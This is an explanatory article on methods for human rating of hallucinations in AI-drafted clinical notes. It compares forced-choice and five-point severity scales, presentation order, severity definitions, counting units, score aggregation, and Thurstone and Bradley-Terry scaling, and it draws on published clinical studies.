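# How people rate hallucinations in clinical text: forced choice, five-point scales and presentation order

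## The rating task: a clinical text, its source and two ways of asking

Large language models draft visit notes, discharge summaries and answers to patients' questions, and clinicians have to decide how far to trust the drafts. A draft can contain hallucinations, which are statements that are false or that the source does not support. The source is the material the draft should be based on, such as the transcript of a visit or all or part of the patient's record. To judge how bad the hallucinations are, researchers usually ask people, most often clinicians, in one of two main ways.

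In a forced choice, the rater sees two texts and must pick one, and cannot call them equal. On a five-point scale, the rater gives a text one of five ordered grades, say from 1 for a trivial fault to 5 for a dangerous one. This scale is ordinal, meaning the grades are ranked but the steps between them may differ in size, so the step from 1 to 2 need not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. Papers in this field mostly call it a Likert scale, after the psychologist Rensis Likert.

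### What raters read and what they check it against

Many visit notes now start as drafts by an ambient scribe, software that listens to the consultation. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes this way and checked 356 of them. Each physician checked notes from their own visits, usually within hours, so the source was largely the physician's memory. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), several of them employees of the scribe company Suki, instead gave outside clinicians the audio and transcript of 97 visits. The two arrangements will catch somewhat different errors, because a physician remembers things that happened in the room but were never said aloud, while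 an outsider can search the transcript for a sentence and find that it is missing.

A discharge summary has a much larger source, the record of a whole hospital stay. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), hospital physicians each had ten minutes to review the record of a stay lasting four to eight days before comparing summaries of it. Nobody can read a whole record in that time, so a rater may doubt a true statement because they didn't see the line that supports it.

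One remedy is to fix the source in advance. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) asked emergency physicians to judge one-sentence summaries against a packet of up to seven notes, the same ones the model could draw on. But the physicians who wrote the competing sentences had met the patient, so they could include something true that wasn't in the packet. The researchers dropped 12 of 111 completed evaluations because the physician's sentence reflected a different main complaint from the one in the model's input.

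Answers to patients' questions draw on general medical knowledge as well as the patient's record. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, collected 2,800 answers from 28 systems and had three experts judge each one against an excerpt from a clinical note. Their form separates two faults that the word "hallucination" usually covers. In 7.3% of judgments, the expert found a statement that the excerpt refuted, and in 3.8%, general knowledge that was wrong or contradictory.

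Studies define "hallucination" differently. Taylor and colleagues reserve the word for material that the software made up and nobody discussed. They call real information from the visit that ended up in the wrong place an "accidental inclusion". A spouse's anxiety medication in the patient's own list would be an accidental inclusion for them. Under the broader definition it is a hallucination, because nothing in the visit supports the claim that the patient takes the drug. A definition can also be too broad. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that a judge who counts every claim not stated directly in the source as a hallucination will flag legitimate clinical inference. For example, such a judge might flag "dysuria" in a note when the patient described burning on urination, although the term adds no new content.

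### Why people still do the rating

Reading this carefully is slow. In an experiment described in *Artificial Authority* (2026), physicians took about ten minutes to rate one summary of a patient's records. An automatic judge, a language model that scores another system's text, took 22 seconds, and its scores agreed strongly with the physicians'.

Hospitals would like to use the 22-second version, and the evidence supports using it for some tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies of automatic judges. Among the 13 that reported simple agreement with experts, the median was 83% and the range was 66% to 96%. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026) reports 93.1% agreement between its judge and physicians when both sorted answers to questions about surgery into the same four categories.

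Finding hallucinations in open text seems to be harder. In their review, Li and colleagues name hallucination detection in clinical summaries as one of the tasks on which LLM judges did poorly. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* (2026) compared six models with radiologists and found consistency scores of only 0.37 to 0.55. The models missed some hallucinations and reported others that did not exist. However, these models were fairly small, and the most common judge in Li and colleagues' review was GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so newer judges may well do better.

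Showing that they do still takes human ratings. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking an automatic judge against physicians separately for every criterion, since a judge that is good at spotting omissions may be poor at judging safety. Human ratings can be unreliable too. In one study that Li and colleagues discuss, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. So the way researchers collect human ratings matters even to someone who plans to automate the rating.

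### One visit, two notes

Suppose the transcript of a visit records no allergies. Note A adds a penicillin allergy. Note B instead adds three trivial details that the transcript doesn't support either: the patient enjoys gardening, found parking easily and thanked the receptionist. The notes are otherwise identical and accurate.

A literal-minded rater who is asked "which note hallucinates more?" will count the hallucinations, three against one, and choose Note B. Almost any clinician who is asked "which is worse?" will choose Note A, because a false allergy can steer a later doctor away from the right antibiotic, while parking doesn't affect treatment. A rater who is asked "how severe is each, 1 to 5?" will give two scores, perhaps 4 for Note A and 1 for Note B.

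Here the grades agree with the choice of Note A as the worse note, but they also show that Note B is close to harmless. If Note B were changed to give the wrong dose of a blood thinner, some raters would still pick Note A as the worse one, and their recorded choice would be the same as before. But the grade for Note B would rise from 1 to 4 or 5.

Published studies have asked clinicians each of these questions or a similar one. Van Veen and colleagues (2023), in *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization*, asked physicians "Which summary includes less false information?" Read literally, this question is about amount, and the answer is Note A. Taylor and colleagues asked physicians to rate severity from 0 to 5 according to potential harm. The physicians gave a 1 to an irrelevant detail about the ability to use a computer and a 4 to a false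 statement that the patient has diabetes, which is roughly the gap between the two invented notes. Palm and colleagues asked only whether hallucinated content was present, and Notes A and B tie on that question.

Real notes also differ in more than their hallucinations, and raters usually have to judge all of it. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, sorted the criteria they found in 142 studies into 17 dimensions under five principles, whose initials spell the framework's name, QUEST. Hallucination falls under the dimension "Fabrication, Falsification, or Plagiarism". Harm is a separate dimension under the same principle, so a rater using QUEST could give Notes A and B similar ratings for fabrication but very different ratings for harm. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2024), in their narrative review *Evaluation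 of Large Language Models for Summarization Tasks in the Medical Domain*, identify seven broad criteria, including hallucination, omission, fluency, and bias or harm. A rater asked only "which note is better?" has to weigh all of these against each other, and the answer may have little to do with the allergy.

### Display and answer are separate decisions

The standard versions of the two methods differ in how many summaries the rater sees and in what the rater is asked to do with them. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) describes a rater using a Likert scale as typically seeing one summary and scoring it without comparing it to others, while a rater making a pairwise comparison sees two summaries and picks the better one. A study can decide separately how many summaries to show and which kind of answer to ask for, so there are four possible combinations.

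| | The rater grades each note | The rater compares the notes |
|---|---|---|
| **One note on the screen at a time** | Note A appears: "How severe, 1 to 5?" Note B appears later, with the same question. | Note A appears, then Note B. Afterwards: "Which was worse?" |
| **Both notes side by side** | Both appear: "How severe is A, 1 to 5? How severe is B, 1 to 5?" | Both appear: "Which is worse?" |

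A rating is independent only if the rater sees the note without its competitor. Ratings in the Davis pilot were independent because the physician had one draft in view and nothing to compare it with.

Golchini and colleagues put both summaries on the screen and asked for a separate 1-to-5 grade for each. Raters could see the other summary while grading each one, though in a spreadsheet their grades look just like independent ratings. *A dataset and benchmark for hospital course summarization* (2024) went further by instructing its five clinicians to assess the summaries of each case comparatively as they graded them from 1 to 5, which makes the grades at least partly comparisons. The terms papers use can obscure this. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) uses "pointwise", which normally means one text at a time, for grades that reviewers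 gave with two responses in front of them. Many papers also write that raters worked "independently" when they mean only that the raters did not confer.

An experiment on machine translation suggests that the display matters even when the question stays the same. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators mark errors and their severity, first with one translation in view and then, for the same task, with two. The same three people judged each translation under both displays. When the same error occurred in both Chinese-to-English translations of a sentence, translators marked the same words in both 27% of the time if they saw the versions separately and 68% of the time if they saw them together. Consistency also rose, from 27% to 47%, between translations that had never shared a screen,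 so working with pairs seems to have changed the translators' habits more generally. The texts were news articles, and nobody has shown that the effect is this large for clinical notes. Still, a physician who notices an invented allergy in one note would probably look for it in the other.

In the remaining display, the rater reads one note after the other and then chooses between them, which demands more of the rater's memory. Psychologists use this display for tones and flashes, which people cannot easily take in two at a time. It might also suit discharge summaries that are too long to fit on one screen together, though a rater who can scroll back is in effect reading them side by side.

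Comparisons also come in several kinds. Palm and colleagues let raters declare a tie, as did Golchini and colleagues, so their preference questions were not forced choices. In a graded preference, the rater also records how strong the preference is. Song and colleagues included one with five answers, from "much better" for one option, through "about the same", to "much better" for the other.

Papers use the name "5-point Likert scale" both for scales that compare two texts and for scales that grade each text separately. Small and colleagues used one whose options ran from summary A being significantly better to summary B being significantly better. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) used one that ran from poor to excellent, and each summary got its own grade. Yet they adapted their definitions of completeness,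 correctness and conciseness from Van Veen and colleagues, whose five-point scale was comparative. Pooling such results by the name of the scale would mix two kinds of measurement.

Grading two notes separately gives more information than comparing them. Two notes graded from 1 to 5 can receive 25 different pairs of grades, but the difference between the grades has only nine possible values, from −4 to 4, and five of the pairs give a difference of zero. A researcher can work out from the grades which note did better, although how much better is less certain because subtraction treats the steps of an ordinal scale as equal. The grades can't be worked out from a comparison. In the study by Small and colleagues, physicians found no difference in freedom from made-up content in 129 of 200 comparisons. Those 129 could be pairs of clean summaries or pairs with equally bad errors, and a researcher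 can't tell which from the answers. Mehri and colleagues also found a tie, but they used grades, and the median correctness grade of 5 for both the physicians' and the model's summaries places both at the top of the scale.

### What raters know about the texts, and where the texts appear

Blinding means that raters do not know who or what wrote a text. Tam and colleagues found that only 41 of their 142 studies reported it, while 20 told raters who the author was and 80 gave no information. Blinding also takes some work, because style can reveal the author. Golchini and colleagues noticed in a pilot that their model used too few of the usual medical abbreviations, so they added a guide to them to its instructions. Van Veen and colleagues made capitalisation and punctuation consistent. Raters still guess who wrote a text, and one physician in the Van Veen study assumed that the model had invented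 a urinary tract infection when a human expert had.

Presentation order is the position in which a rater sees each text, whether first or second, left or right, early or late in a session. Because position alone can sway a judgment, Golchini et al. and Mehri et al. both randomised the order within each pair.

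## What makes one hallucination more severe than another

People use "severity" to mean at least four things: how many unsupported statements a note contains, whether those statements are false, how confidently and specifically they are stated, and whether somebody could come to harm by believing them. Note B has more unsupported statements, with its three trivial details, but Note A's invented allergy could do more harm.

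| Measure | Note A | Note B | Worse note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statements | 1 | 3 | B |
| Statements the source contradicts | 1 if the patient denied having allergies, 0 if nobody asked | 0 | A, or a tie |
| Confidence and detail | One flat, specific statement | Three flat, specific statements | A tie, or B |
| Possible harm | Doctors may avoid the best antibiotic | Almost none | A |

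A statement can be unsupported and still be true. The patient in Note B may well enjoy gardening even though the transcript doesn't mention it. The same goes for the allergy if nobody asked about allergies. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) separates errors on a similar basis. Emergency physicians checked 100 summaries by a 2023 version of GPT-4 against the original notes. They called an error an inaccuracy if the original note held the correct information, and a hallucination if it didn't. One physician then scored each error's potential for harm from 0 to 7. Inaccuracies averaged 0.70 and hallucinations 0.42, which fits the idea that getting a recorded fact wrong is worse than inventing one. But there were only ten inaccuracies, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

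Confidence matters because it changes what a reader does next. *AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026), which describes a system for finding and correcting hallucinations, gives the example of a record in which a scan raises the possibility of a benign tumour and the pathology result is pending. The generated summary states that the pathology is a benign tumour. Nearly all of that comes from the record, but the model added the certainty. A doctor who would have looked for the pending result may not do so after reading that the tumour is benign.

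A hedged hallucination can be more harmful than a confident one. Many doctors would avoid prescribing penicillin after reading "possible penicillin allergy", while "enjoys gardening, especially roses" is harmless even though it is confident and detailed.

### How studies define severity

Most of the clinical studies grade an error by what could happen to the patient. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) called a hallucination major if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and minor otherwise. They ran 18 experiments, most with a different prompt or workflow for GPT-4, and collected 450 notes based on consultation transcripts. Two doctors checked each of the 12,999 sentences against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They found hallucinations in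 191 sentences (1.47%) and judged 84 of those (44%) to be major.

Those rates come from a 2023 version of GPT-4, tested with both good and bad set-ups. In one experiment, GPT-4 first broke the transcript into separate facts, and the resulting 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the study's total. One of the best prompts led to a single major hallucination in 25 notes. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, which was using the first of these prompts in its product. The definitions remain more useful than the rates, and *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction between clinically significant errors, which could influence diagnosis, treatment or management, and insignificant ones.

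Asgari and colleagues also placed each major error on a grid adapted from safety rules for medical devices, because "major" covers both an error that leads to an unnecessary blood test and one that kills. One axis is the consequence, which runs from "minor", such as a brief upset for one patient, to "catastrophic", such as several deaths. "Major" has a different meaning on this axis, the death or permanent incapacity of one patient, so a hallucination classed as major can have a "minor" consequence.

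The other axis is likelihood, which the researchers based on how often errors appeared in the notes. The severity measure therefore depends partly on the number of errors, but not on the chance that an error already in the note will reach the patient. A patient who is wrongly told "I see you're allergic to penicillin" can correct the error on the spot, but few patients would notice a wrong kidney test result.

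Other researchers use more levels of harm. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians sorted bad recommendations into five World Health Organization classes of harm: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. Williams and colleagues used an eight-level scale, from no potential for harm to potential for death. Both scales would rate Note A as more harmful than Note B.

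A five-level scale can also measure how fully a model fabricates an answer, regardless of harm. In *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. They generated 600 images with a crucial detail missing, such as a badge with no legible name, and asked for that detail in increasingly forceful terms. A response scored 1 if the model refused, 2 if it described the scene without giving the detail, 3 if it gave a hedged or partial guess, 4 if it gave a confident, specific answer, and 5 if it gave an elaborate or structured fabrication.

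On this scale, severity means how definite a model's made-up answer is, so a made-up time on a watch would score the same as a made-up dose on a medicine bottle. The scores came from GPT-4o-mini, another language model, which was given the question and the answer but not the image. People judged only whether a hallucination had occurred. The scale separates cautious guesses from bold ones, as its designers intended, but a hospital couldn't use it to judge which of two notes is more dangerous.

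Piya and Beheshti used "severity" in another sense. Their raters scored "hallucination severity" from 1 to 5, where 5 meant extensive fabricated or contradictory information. This scale mostly measures amount, so a rater who followed it closely could give Note B the higher score.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measures risk without checking for errors, so experts don't need to agree on what is correct. Its method looks for language that could lead to harm if someone acted on it, such as treatment instructions, contraindications and cues about urgency. However, good and bad advice to stop a drug contain the same kind of language. The result is therefore closer to how harmful the text would be if it were wrong than to how severe a hallucination is.

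The definition of a hallucination can itself include harm. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* defines one as added clinical information that the reference text neither contains nor entails, "especially when such additions could affect patient care". A rater using this definition might not count the gardening, the parking or the receptionist. Leaving out such trivial cases lowers the number of hallucinations and raises their average severity, even though the notes are the same.

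### Does an inference count?

The simplest rule is that anything the source doesn't state is a hallucination. Piya and Beheshti gave this rule to the language model that checked their summaries, and told it not to use clinical knowledge, common sense or plausibility. Being this strict makes sense because hallucinations in clinical text are usually plausible, so a checker that accepts whatever sounds medically reasonable will miss many of them.

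But the rule also flags ordinary medical wording, such as "dysuria" for burning on urination. *Exploring Robustness in Doctor-Patient Conversation Summarization* (2024) counted medical terms as hallucinated if they appeared in a note but not in the conversation. Even the reference notes contained such terms, partly because they used synonyms for words in the conversation.

*Beyond Literal Summarization* measures how much the hallucination rate depends on the judging rule. Researchers at the software vendor Augnito generated notes from 100 visit transcripts and had a language model judge them in two ways. The strict judge flagged every claim that the transcript didn't state directly, and the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. The lenient judge accepted paraphrases, equivalent drug names and reasonable medical inferences, and could look up terms in a medical knowledge base. Its average was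 9.1%, close to the 10.4% from human annotators.

This is good evidence that a strict rule inflates hallucination rates, but weaker evidence that the lenient judge is right. The comparison with humans uses only averages, and two judges can each flag about a tenth of the claims while disagreeing about which ones. The paper does print one visit in full, so readers can test the argument on some hard cases.

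A man has had burning stomach pain for three weeks and has taken ibuprofen almost daily for six months. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, prescribes a drug to protect the stomach and orders a test for a bacterium that causes ulcers, but never names a diagnosis. The generated note lists an inferred one, "peptic ulcer disease". The strict judge flagged this, but the lenient judge accepted it.

The flat diagnosis of peptic ulcer disease is too certain, because the doctor had told the patient that they needed to do some tests. "Suspected peptic ulcer disease" would be a fair inference, and most clinicians would probably agree that an ulcer is a reasonable guess. The lenient judge also accepted a claim that drugs like ibuprofen caused the ulcer. Asgari and colleagues count a cause as a hallucination if the transcript doesn't state it, and 20 of their 191 hallucinations were of this type.

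Doctors often record normal findings in stock phrases, and the generated note describes the patient as "alert, in no acute distress", although nobody said this aloud. The lenient judge accepted the phrase as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs, but the transcript contains no vital signs. The phrase is probably true, but it is a guess because the software, unlike the doctor, couldn't see the patient.

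The fact that doctors write this way is not very reassuring, either. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) had observers follow nine trainee emergency physicians through 180 patient encounters. The observers could corroborate only 53.2% of the body systems the physicians recorded examining. They may have missed some quick or silent examinations, but probably not enough to explain the whole gap.

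Williams and colleagues counted seven cases in which GPT-4 added instructions about when to return to the emergency department. A lenient judge might accept these additions because doctors routinely give such instructions. But if the doctor forgot to give them, the record contains a warning that the patient never heard.

The patient with stomach pain says he smoked for about fifteen years, and the note records "a 15 pack-year history". A pack-year is one pack a day for a year, so the figure assumes that he smoked exactly one pack a day, which nobody said. A reader could mistake it for a direct conversion of his answer. At two packs a day he would have 30 pack-years, and the difference can decide whether a former smoker is offered screening for lung cancer. The figure doesn't appear in the paper's breakdown of claims from this visit.

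These cases suggest a narrower test than whether a clinician would accept the statement. An inference is fair if the source contains the facts it rests on and the note expresses as much doubt as the doctor did. Writing "lisinopril" when the patient said "Zestril", a brand name for the same drug, passes this test, as does "suspected ulcer". The pack-years and the absence of distress fail, although the second is trivial and deserves a low severity score. Raters who can give a low score have less reason to argue about whether a statement counts as a hallucination.

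An omission isn't a hallucination under either rule, because it adds no unsupported statement to the note, but it can do the same damage. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe that recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies, and classes this as incorrect content. A blank field would have been an omission, and would also have put the patient at risk. The false statement is somewhat worse because it gives the next clinician no reason to ask about allergies.

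Asgari and colleagues counted omissions separately. The notes left out 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and the doctors judged 286 of these omissions (16.7%) to be major. A larger share of hallucinations was major (44%), but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. Counting only hallucinations would therefore have missed most of the major errors in these notes.

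Williams and colleagues found the opposite order, with average harm of 0.67 for omissions and 0.42 for hallucinations. This may be partly because they classed contradictions of the original note as inaccuracies, whereas Asgari and colleagues counted them as hallucinations and found them especially worrying. Some other studies include omissions in the hallucination rate, as *Beyond human ears* points out, which makes published rates hard to compare.

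### Statement, sentence or whole text

Suppose Note B puts its three invented details in one sentence: "The patient enjoys gardening, found parking easily and thanked the receptionist." A rater who counts statements still finds three hallucinations, but one who counts sentences finds only one, which ties Note B with Note A. If Note A mentions the allergy again in the treatment plan, it has two hallucinated sentences and becomes the worse note by count as well, although it contains no new misinformation.

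The unit also changes how alarming a result sounds. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences, while Williams and colleagues found them in 42% of summaries. Per document, the rates are much closer, at 0.42 hallucinated sentences per note in the first study and 0.48 hallucinations per summary (48 in 100 summaries) in the second. The definitions and documents differ, so this comparison isn't precise, but most of the apparent gap comes from dividing by sentences in one study and by documents in the other.

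Rating smaller units of text can make raters more consistent, but it has drawbacks. In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) took 100 real questions from patients and paired each with one answer from physicians, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Six physicians rated the 300 answers, with three physicians per answer. In the coarse version, they rated the whole answer on a five-point scale for correctness, for relevance and for whether it communicated risks. In the fine-grained version, they rated up to six sentences per answer, each highlighted in turn within the whole answer. The physicians alternated between blocks of each version, so that neither always came first.

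| | Whole answer | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Agreement on relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Agreement on communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Average time per answer | 239 seconds | 460 seconds |

The agreement statistic equals 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Rating individual sentences raised agreement on correctness, probably because a rater can check one claim at a time, but lowered it on relevance, which depends on how a sentence fits into the answer. Agreement on communicating risks was low in both versions, and the improvement from rating sentences mostly disappeared when the researchers combined those ratings into a verdict on the whole answer. To judge how well an answer communicates risks, a physician has to decide what it should have contained, as with omissions.

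Rating individual sentences may not have to take longer than rating the whole answer. Checking three sentences per answer takes about as long, and ratings of three correlated above 0.8 with ratings of six. Checking only some sentences works for estimating a system's average accuracy, but it would be a poor way to check a particular note for dangerous errors, because a false allergy could be in a sentence that nobody read.

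Whether raters judged whole answers or individual sentences also affected which answers did best. On a scale from 0 to 1, the physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness when judged whole and 0.99 when judged by sentence, while GPT-4's went only from 0.92 to 0.98. Bologna and colleagues suggest that raters judging whole answers penalised the physicians for being brief, since their answers were the shortest. If so, a rater who is asked about errors in a whole text may be partly rating how thorough it seems. Raters judging by sentence may also have missed some real errors, such as two doses that look fine separately but conflict, though it seems unlikely that this happened often enough to explain the whole gap.

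*CQA-Eval* measured correctness, not severity, so raters could mark a sentence incorrect for either a harmless error or a dangerous one. Raters may agree less about how much harm a wrong sentence could do than about whether it is wrong.

### Combining several errors into one score

Anyone who rates errors one at a time needs a rule for combining the ratings into a score for the whole text. The obvious options are to take the highest rating, the sum or the average. If a text contains a false allergy rated 4 for severity and a trivial error rated 1, these rules give scores of 4, 5 and 2.5.

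| | Worst error | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note A: one false allergy | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Note B: three trivial details | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Note B with five trivial details | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Note A with Note B's three details added | 4 | 7 | 1.75 |

The average is the easiest to reject because adding mistakes can improve a text's score. Adding three trivial errors to Note A lowers its score from 4 to 1.75. Averaging over many errors also hides rare, severe ones. The most harmful error that Williams and colleagues found was in a summary that attributed a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. That error scored 6 out of 7 and accounted for about 30% of the harm points for all 48 hallucinations, but the average score was 0.42.

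If the scores are added up, enough trivial details outweigh a false allergy. Adding might be reasonable for faults that each waste a little of a doctor's time, but no number of invented details about gardening makes a note as dangerous as a false allergy does. The result also depends on where the scale starts. If trivial details score 0 instead of 1, and the allergy 3 instead of 4, Note B scores 0 however many details it contains. Shifting the scale this way can change which text has the larger sum, but never which has the worst error.

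The worst-error rule avoids these problems, but it ignores every error except the worst. If a false allergy, a wrong dose and an invented operation each score 4, a note with all three gets the same score as a note with only the false allergy. Bologna and colleagues used a blunt version of this rule for correctness, counting a whole answer as incorrect if any sentence in it was incorrect.

A researcher can also ask for an overall impression and let the rater decide how to combine the errors. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* reports scores for both individual errors and whole summaries, on a harm scale from 0 to 7. Individual errors were about equally harmful in the model's summaries (1.35) and the physicians' (1.34), but the model's summaries as a whole averaged 0.84 and the physicians' 0.36. The model's summaries also contained more errors, about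 2.9 each against 1.8, which the scores for individual errors don't reflect.

The reviewers don't seem to have rated each summary by its worst error, either. Five errors in the physicians' summaries scored 4 or more, but no physician's summary scored that high overall. Averaging across reviewers could explain some of this. The reviewers may also have expected a reader to notice the error, or been reassured by the rest of the text.

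Another drawback of overall impressions is that they reflect faults other than hallucinations. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared 256 hospital records written by physicians with versions from two late-2025 models, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Fabrications were about equally common, at 0.24 per record for GPT-5.1, 0.26 for DeepSeek and 0.28 for the physicians. But harm scores for whole records were higher for the models, at 0.71 and 0.82 against 0.45, probably mainly because the models left out more than twice as much relevant information. The paper reports this difference in harm as non-significant, but its averages and standard deviations imply that it is well beyond chance.

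The severity of the worst error is probably the best single score for deciding whether a note is safe to sign, since one false allergy is enough to hurt someone. Counts of errors at each level of harm are more informative for comparing systems over hundreds of notes, because readers can apply whatever rule they prefer.

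## Forced-choice preference: deciding which of two texts is worse

In a forced-choice study of hallucinations, a rater reads two notes about the same visit, usually side by side, and checks them against the transcript. The rater then has to pick one in answer to a question such as "Which note contains the more serious hallucination?" Other raters judge the same pair, and the researcher repeats this with other pairs. The researcher then counts how often raters picked each note over each of the others, and a statistical model can turn these counts into scores.

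Comparing every pair of n texts takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four texts and 44,850 for 300. Clinical researchers mostly avoid making this many comparisons by comparing only texts that different systems produced from the same source, and then scoring the systems instead of the individual texts. This also means the rater reads one source for each choice instead of two.

### Turning choices into scores

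If every rater picked the same text from a pair, the tally would show which one they thought was worse but not by how much. The standard models estimate the size of the difference from how much raters disagree. Louis Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that people who compare the same two things repeatedly don't always give the same answer. He concluded that the impression each thing makes on an observer varies around a typical value.

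For hallucinations, call the typical perceived severity of a text μ. Each time a rater reads the text, their impression differs from μ by a random error with standard deviation σ, and they pick whichever text seems worse at that moment. In the simplest version of the model, σ is the same for both texts and the errors are independent. The difference between the two impressions then has a standard deviation of σ√2, and the chance that the rater judges text B worse than text A is

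Φ((μB − μA) / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z.

If B is more severe than A by 0.5σ, raters pick B about 64% of the time, because 0.5/√2 is about 0.35 and Φ(0.35) is about 0.64. A gap of σ gives 76%, and a gap of 2σ gives 92%. When 64% of raters pick B, researchers use the formula in reverse to infer that the gap is about 0.5σ.

This scale measures the gap between two errors in units of the raters' inconsistency, which has no fixed relation to harm. Nearly all raters would judge both a false allergy and a fatal overdose to be worse than an invented remark about parking. If the raters are unanimous on both pairs, the formula gives an infinite gap for each, and the researcher cannot tell from these pairs that the overdose is more harmful. The researcher would need to add intermediate errors, close enough in severity for raters to disagree about them.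 Thurstone recognised that nearly unanimous splits also give unreliable estimates. With 100 raters, one changed answer moves the estimated gap by about 0.4σ if the split is 99 to 1, but by less than 0.04σ if it is 55 to 45.

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that is easier to calculate with than Thurstone's. Each text i has a positive score αi, and the chance that a rater picks text i over text j is αi / (αi + αj). If 64 of 100 raters pick B as the worse text, B's score is about 1.8 times A's (64/36). Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, writes both models as a single formula in which the chance depends only on the difference μi − μj. Thurstone's model uses a normal curve, and Bradley and Terry's uses the similar logistic curve, with μ as the logarithm of α.

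To see how a tally becomes scores, suppose three scribes, X, Y and Z, each write notes on the same 60 visits. For each visit and each pair of scribes, a physician picks the note with the worse hallucination.

| Scribes compared | Times the physician picked each as worse |
|---|---|
| X and Y | X 40, Y 20 |
| Y and Z | Y 40, Z 20 |
| X and Z | X 48, Z 12 |

X has 88 picks in total, Y has 60 and Z has 32. A computer can start by giving all three the same score, which predicts 60 picks each. It then raises X's score, lowers Z's, and keeps adjusting until the predicted totals match the real ones, which happens when the scores are in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. With these scores, for example, X should be picked as worse than Z in 4/5 of 60 visits, which is 48. Higher scores are worse here because the question asked for the worse note. Most published studies ask for the better one, so a high score in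 them is good.

When every pair meets equally often, counting how often each scribe is picked as worse ranks the scribes in the same order as the model. The model is more useful when the pairing is uneven, because a scribe compared mostly with better ones will be picked as worse more often than its quality warrants. Researchers can also add a term for the advantage of appearing first, much as baseball models do for home advantage.

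### Harsh raters and divided raters

Suppose one physician finds every hallucination more serious than her colleagues do, by the same amount, h. She perceives the severity of the two notes as μA + h and μB + h. The difference is still μB − μA, so her harshness doesn't affect which note she picks. But if she graded one note and a lenient colleague graded the other, the note she graded would look worse than it should.

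A rater's mood cancels in the same way when it affects both texts. Thurstone gave the example of someone in a generous mood who sees more merit in both of two handwriting samples. He represented this as a correlation r between the two errors, which makes the standard deviation of the difference σ√(2(1 − r)). A shared mood therefore makes choices more consistent. If the gap is 0.5σ, raters pick B 69% of the time when r is 0.5, compared with 64% when r is 0. Thurstone also described the opposite effect, in which one unusually fine sample makes the other look poorer, but he expected it to be slight for things as complex as handwriting.

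A rater's harshness towards one type of error doesn't cancel out in a forced choice. Suppose Note C contains a wrong dose and Note D an invented psychiatric diagnosis. If the pharmacists on a panel always pick C as worse, and an equal number of psychiatrists always pick D, the split is 50–50. The model gives the two notes equal severity, as it would if every rater had tossed a coin. When Thurstone extended his law from one observer to a group, he assumed that the group wasn't "split in some curious way".

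There is some evidence of such splits among clinicians. Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, had physicians compare answers from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with answers from two medical models made by John Snow Labs, the company where most of the researchers worked. The physicians saw the answers in shuffled order and didn't know which model had written each one. When three of them judged which answer was more factual, their agreement was close to chance, at 0.08 or 0.14 depending on the formula, where 1 is perfect. But when they repeated the task two weeks later, they made the same judgments about 83% of the time.

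The physicians agreed with their own earlier answers more than with their colleagues' answers. Random error would have made the two levels of agreement about equal, so the physicians seem to have had stable but different standards. They may also have remembered some of their earlier answers, and the agreement statistic treats the answers as numbers on a scale, which doesn't suit them well. Even so, the difference is large enough to cast doubt on the idea that a split vote means the texts differ only slightly.

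### Judging hallucinations or judging the whole text

Thurstone's first requirement was to specify what the observer should compare. Asking raters which note is better overall can lead to a very different result from asking which has the more serious hallucination.

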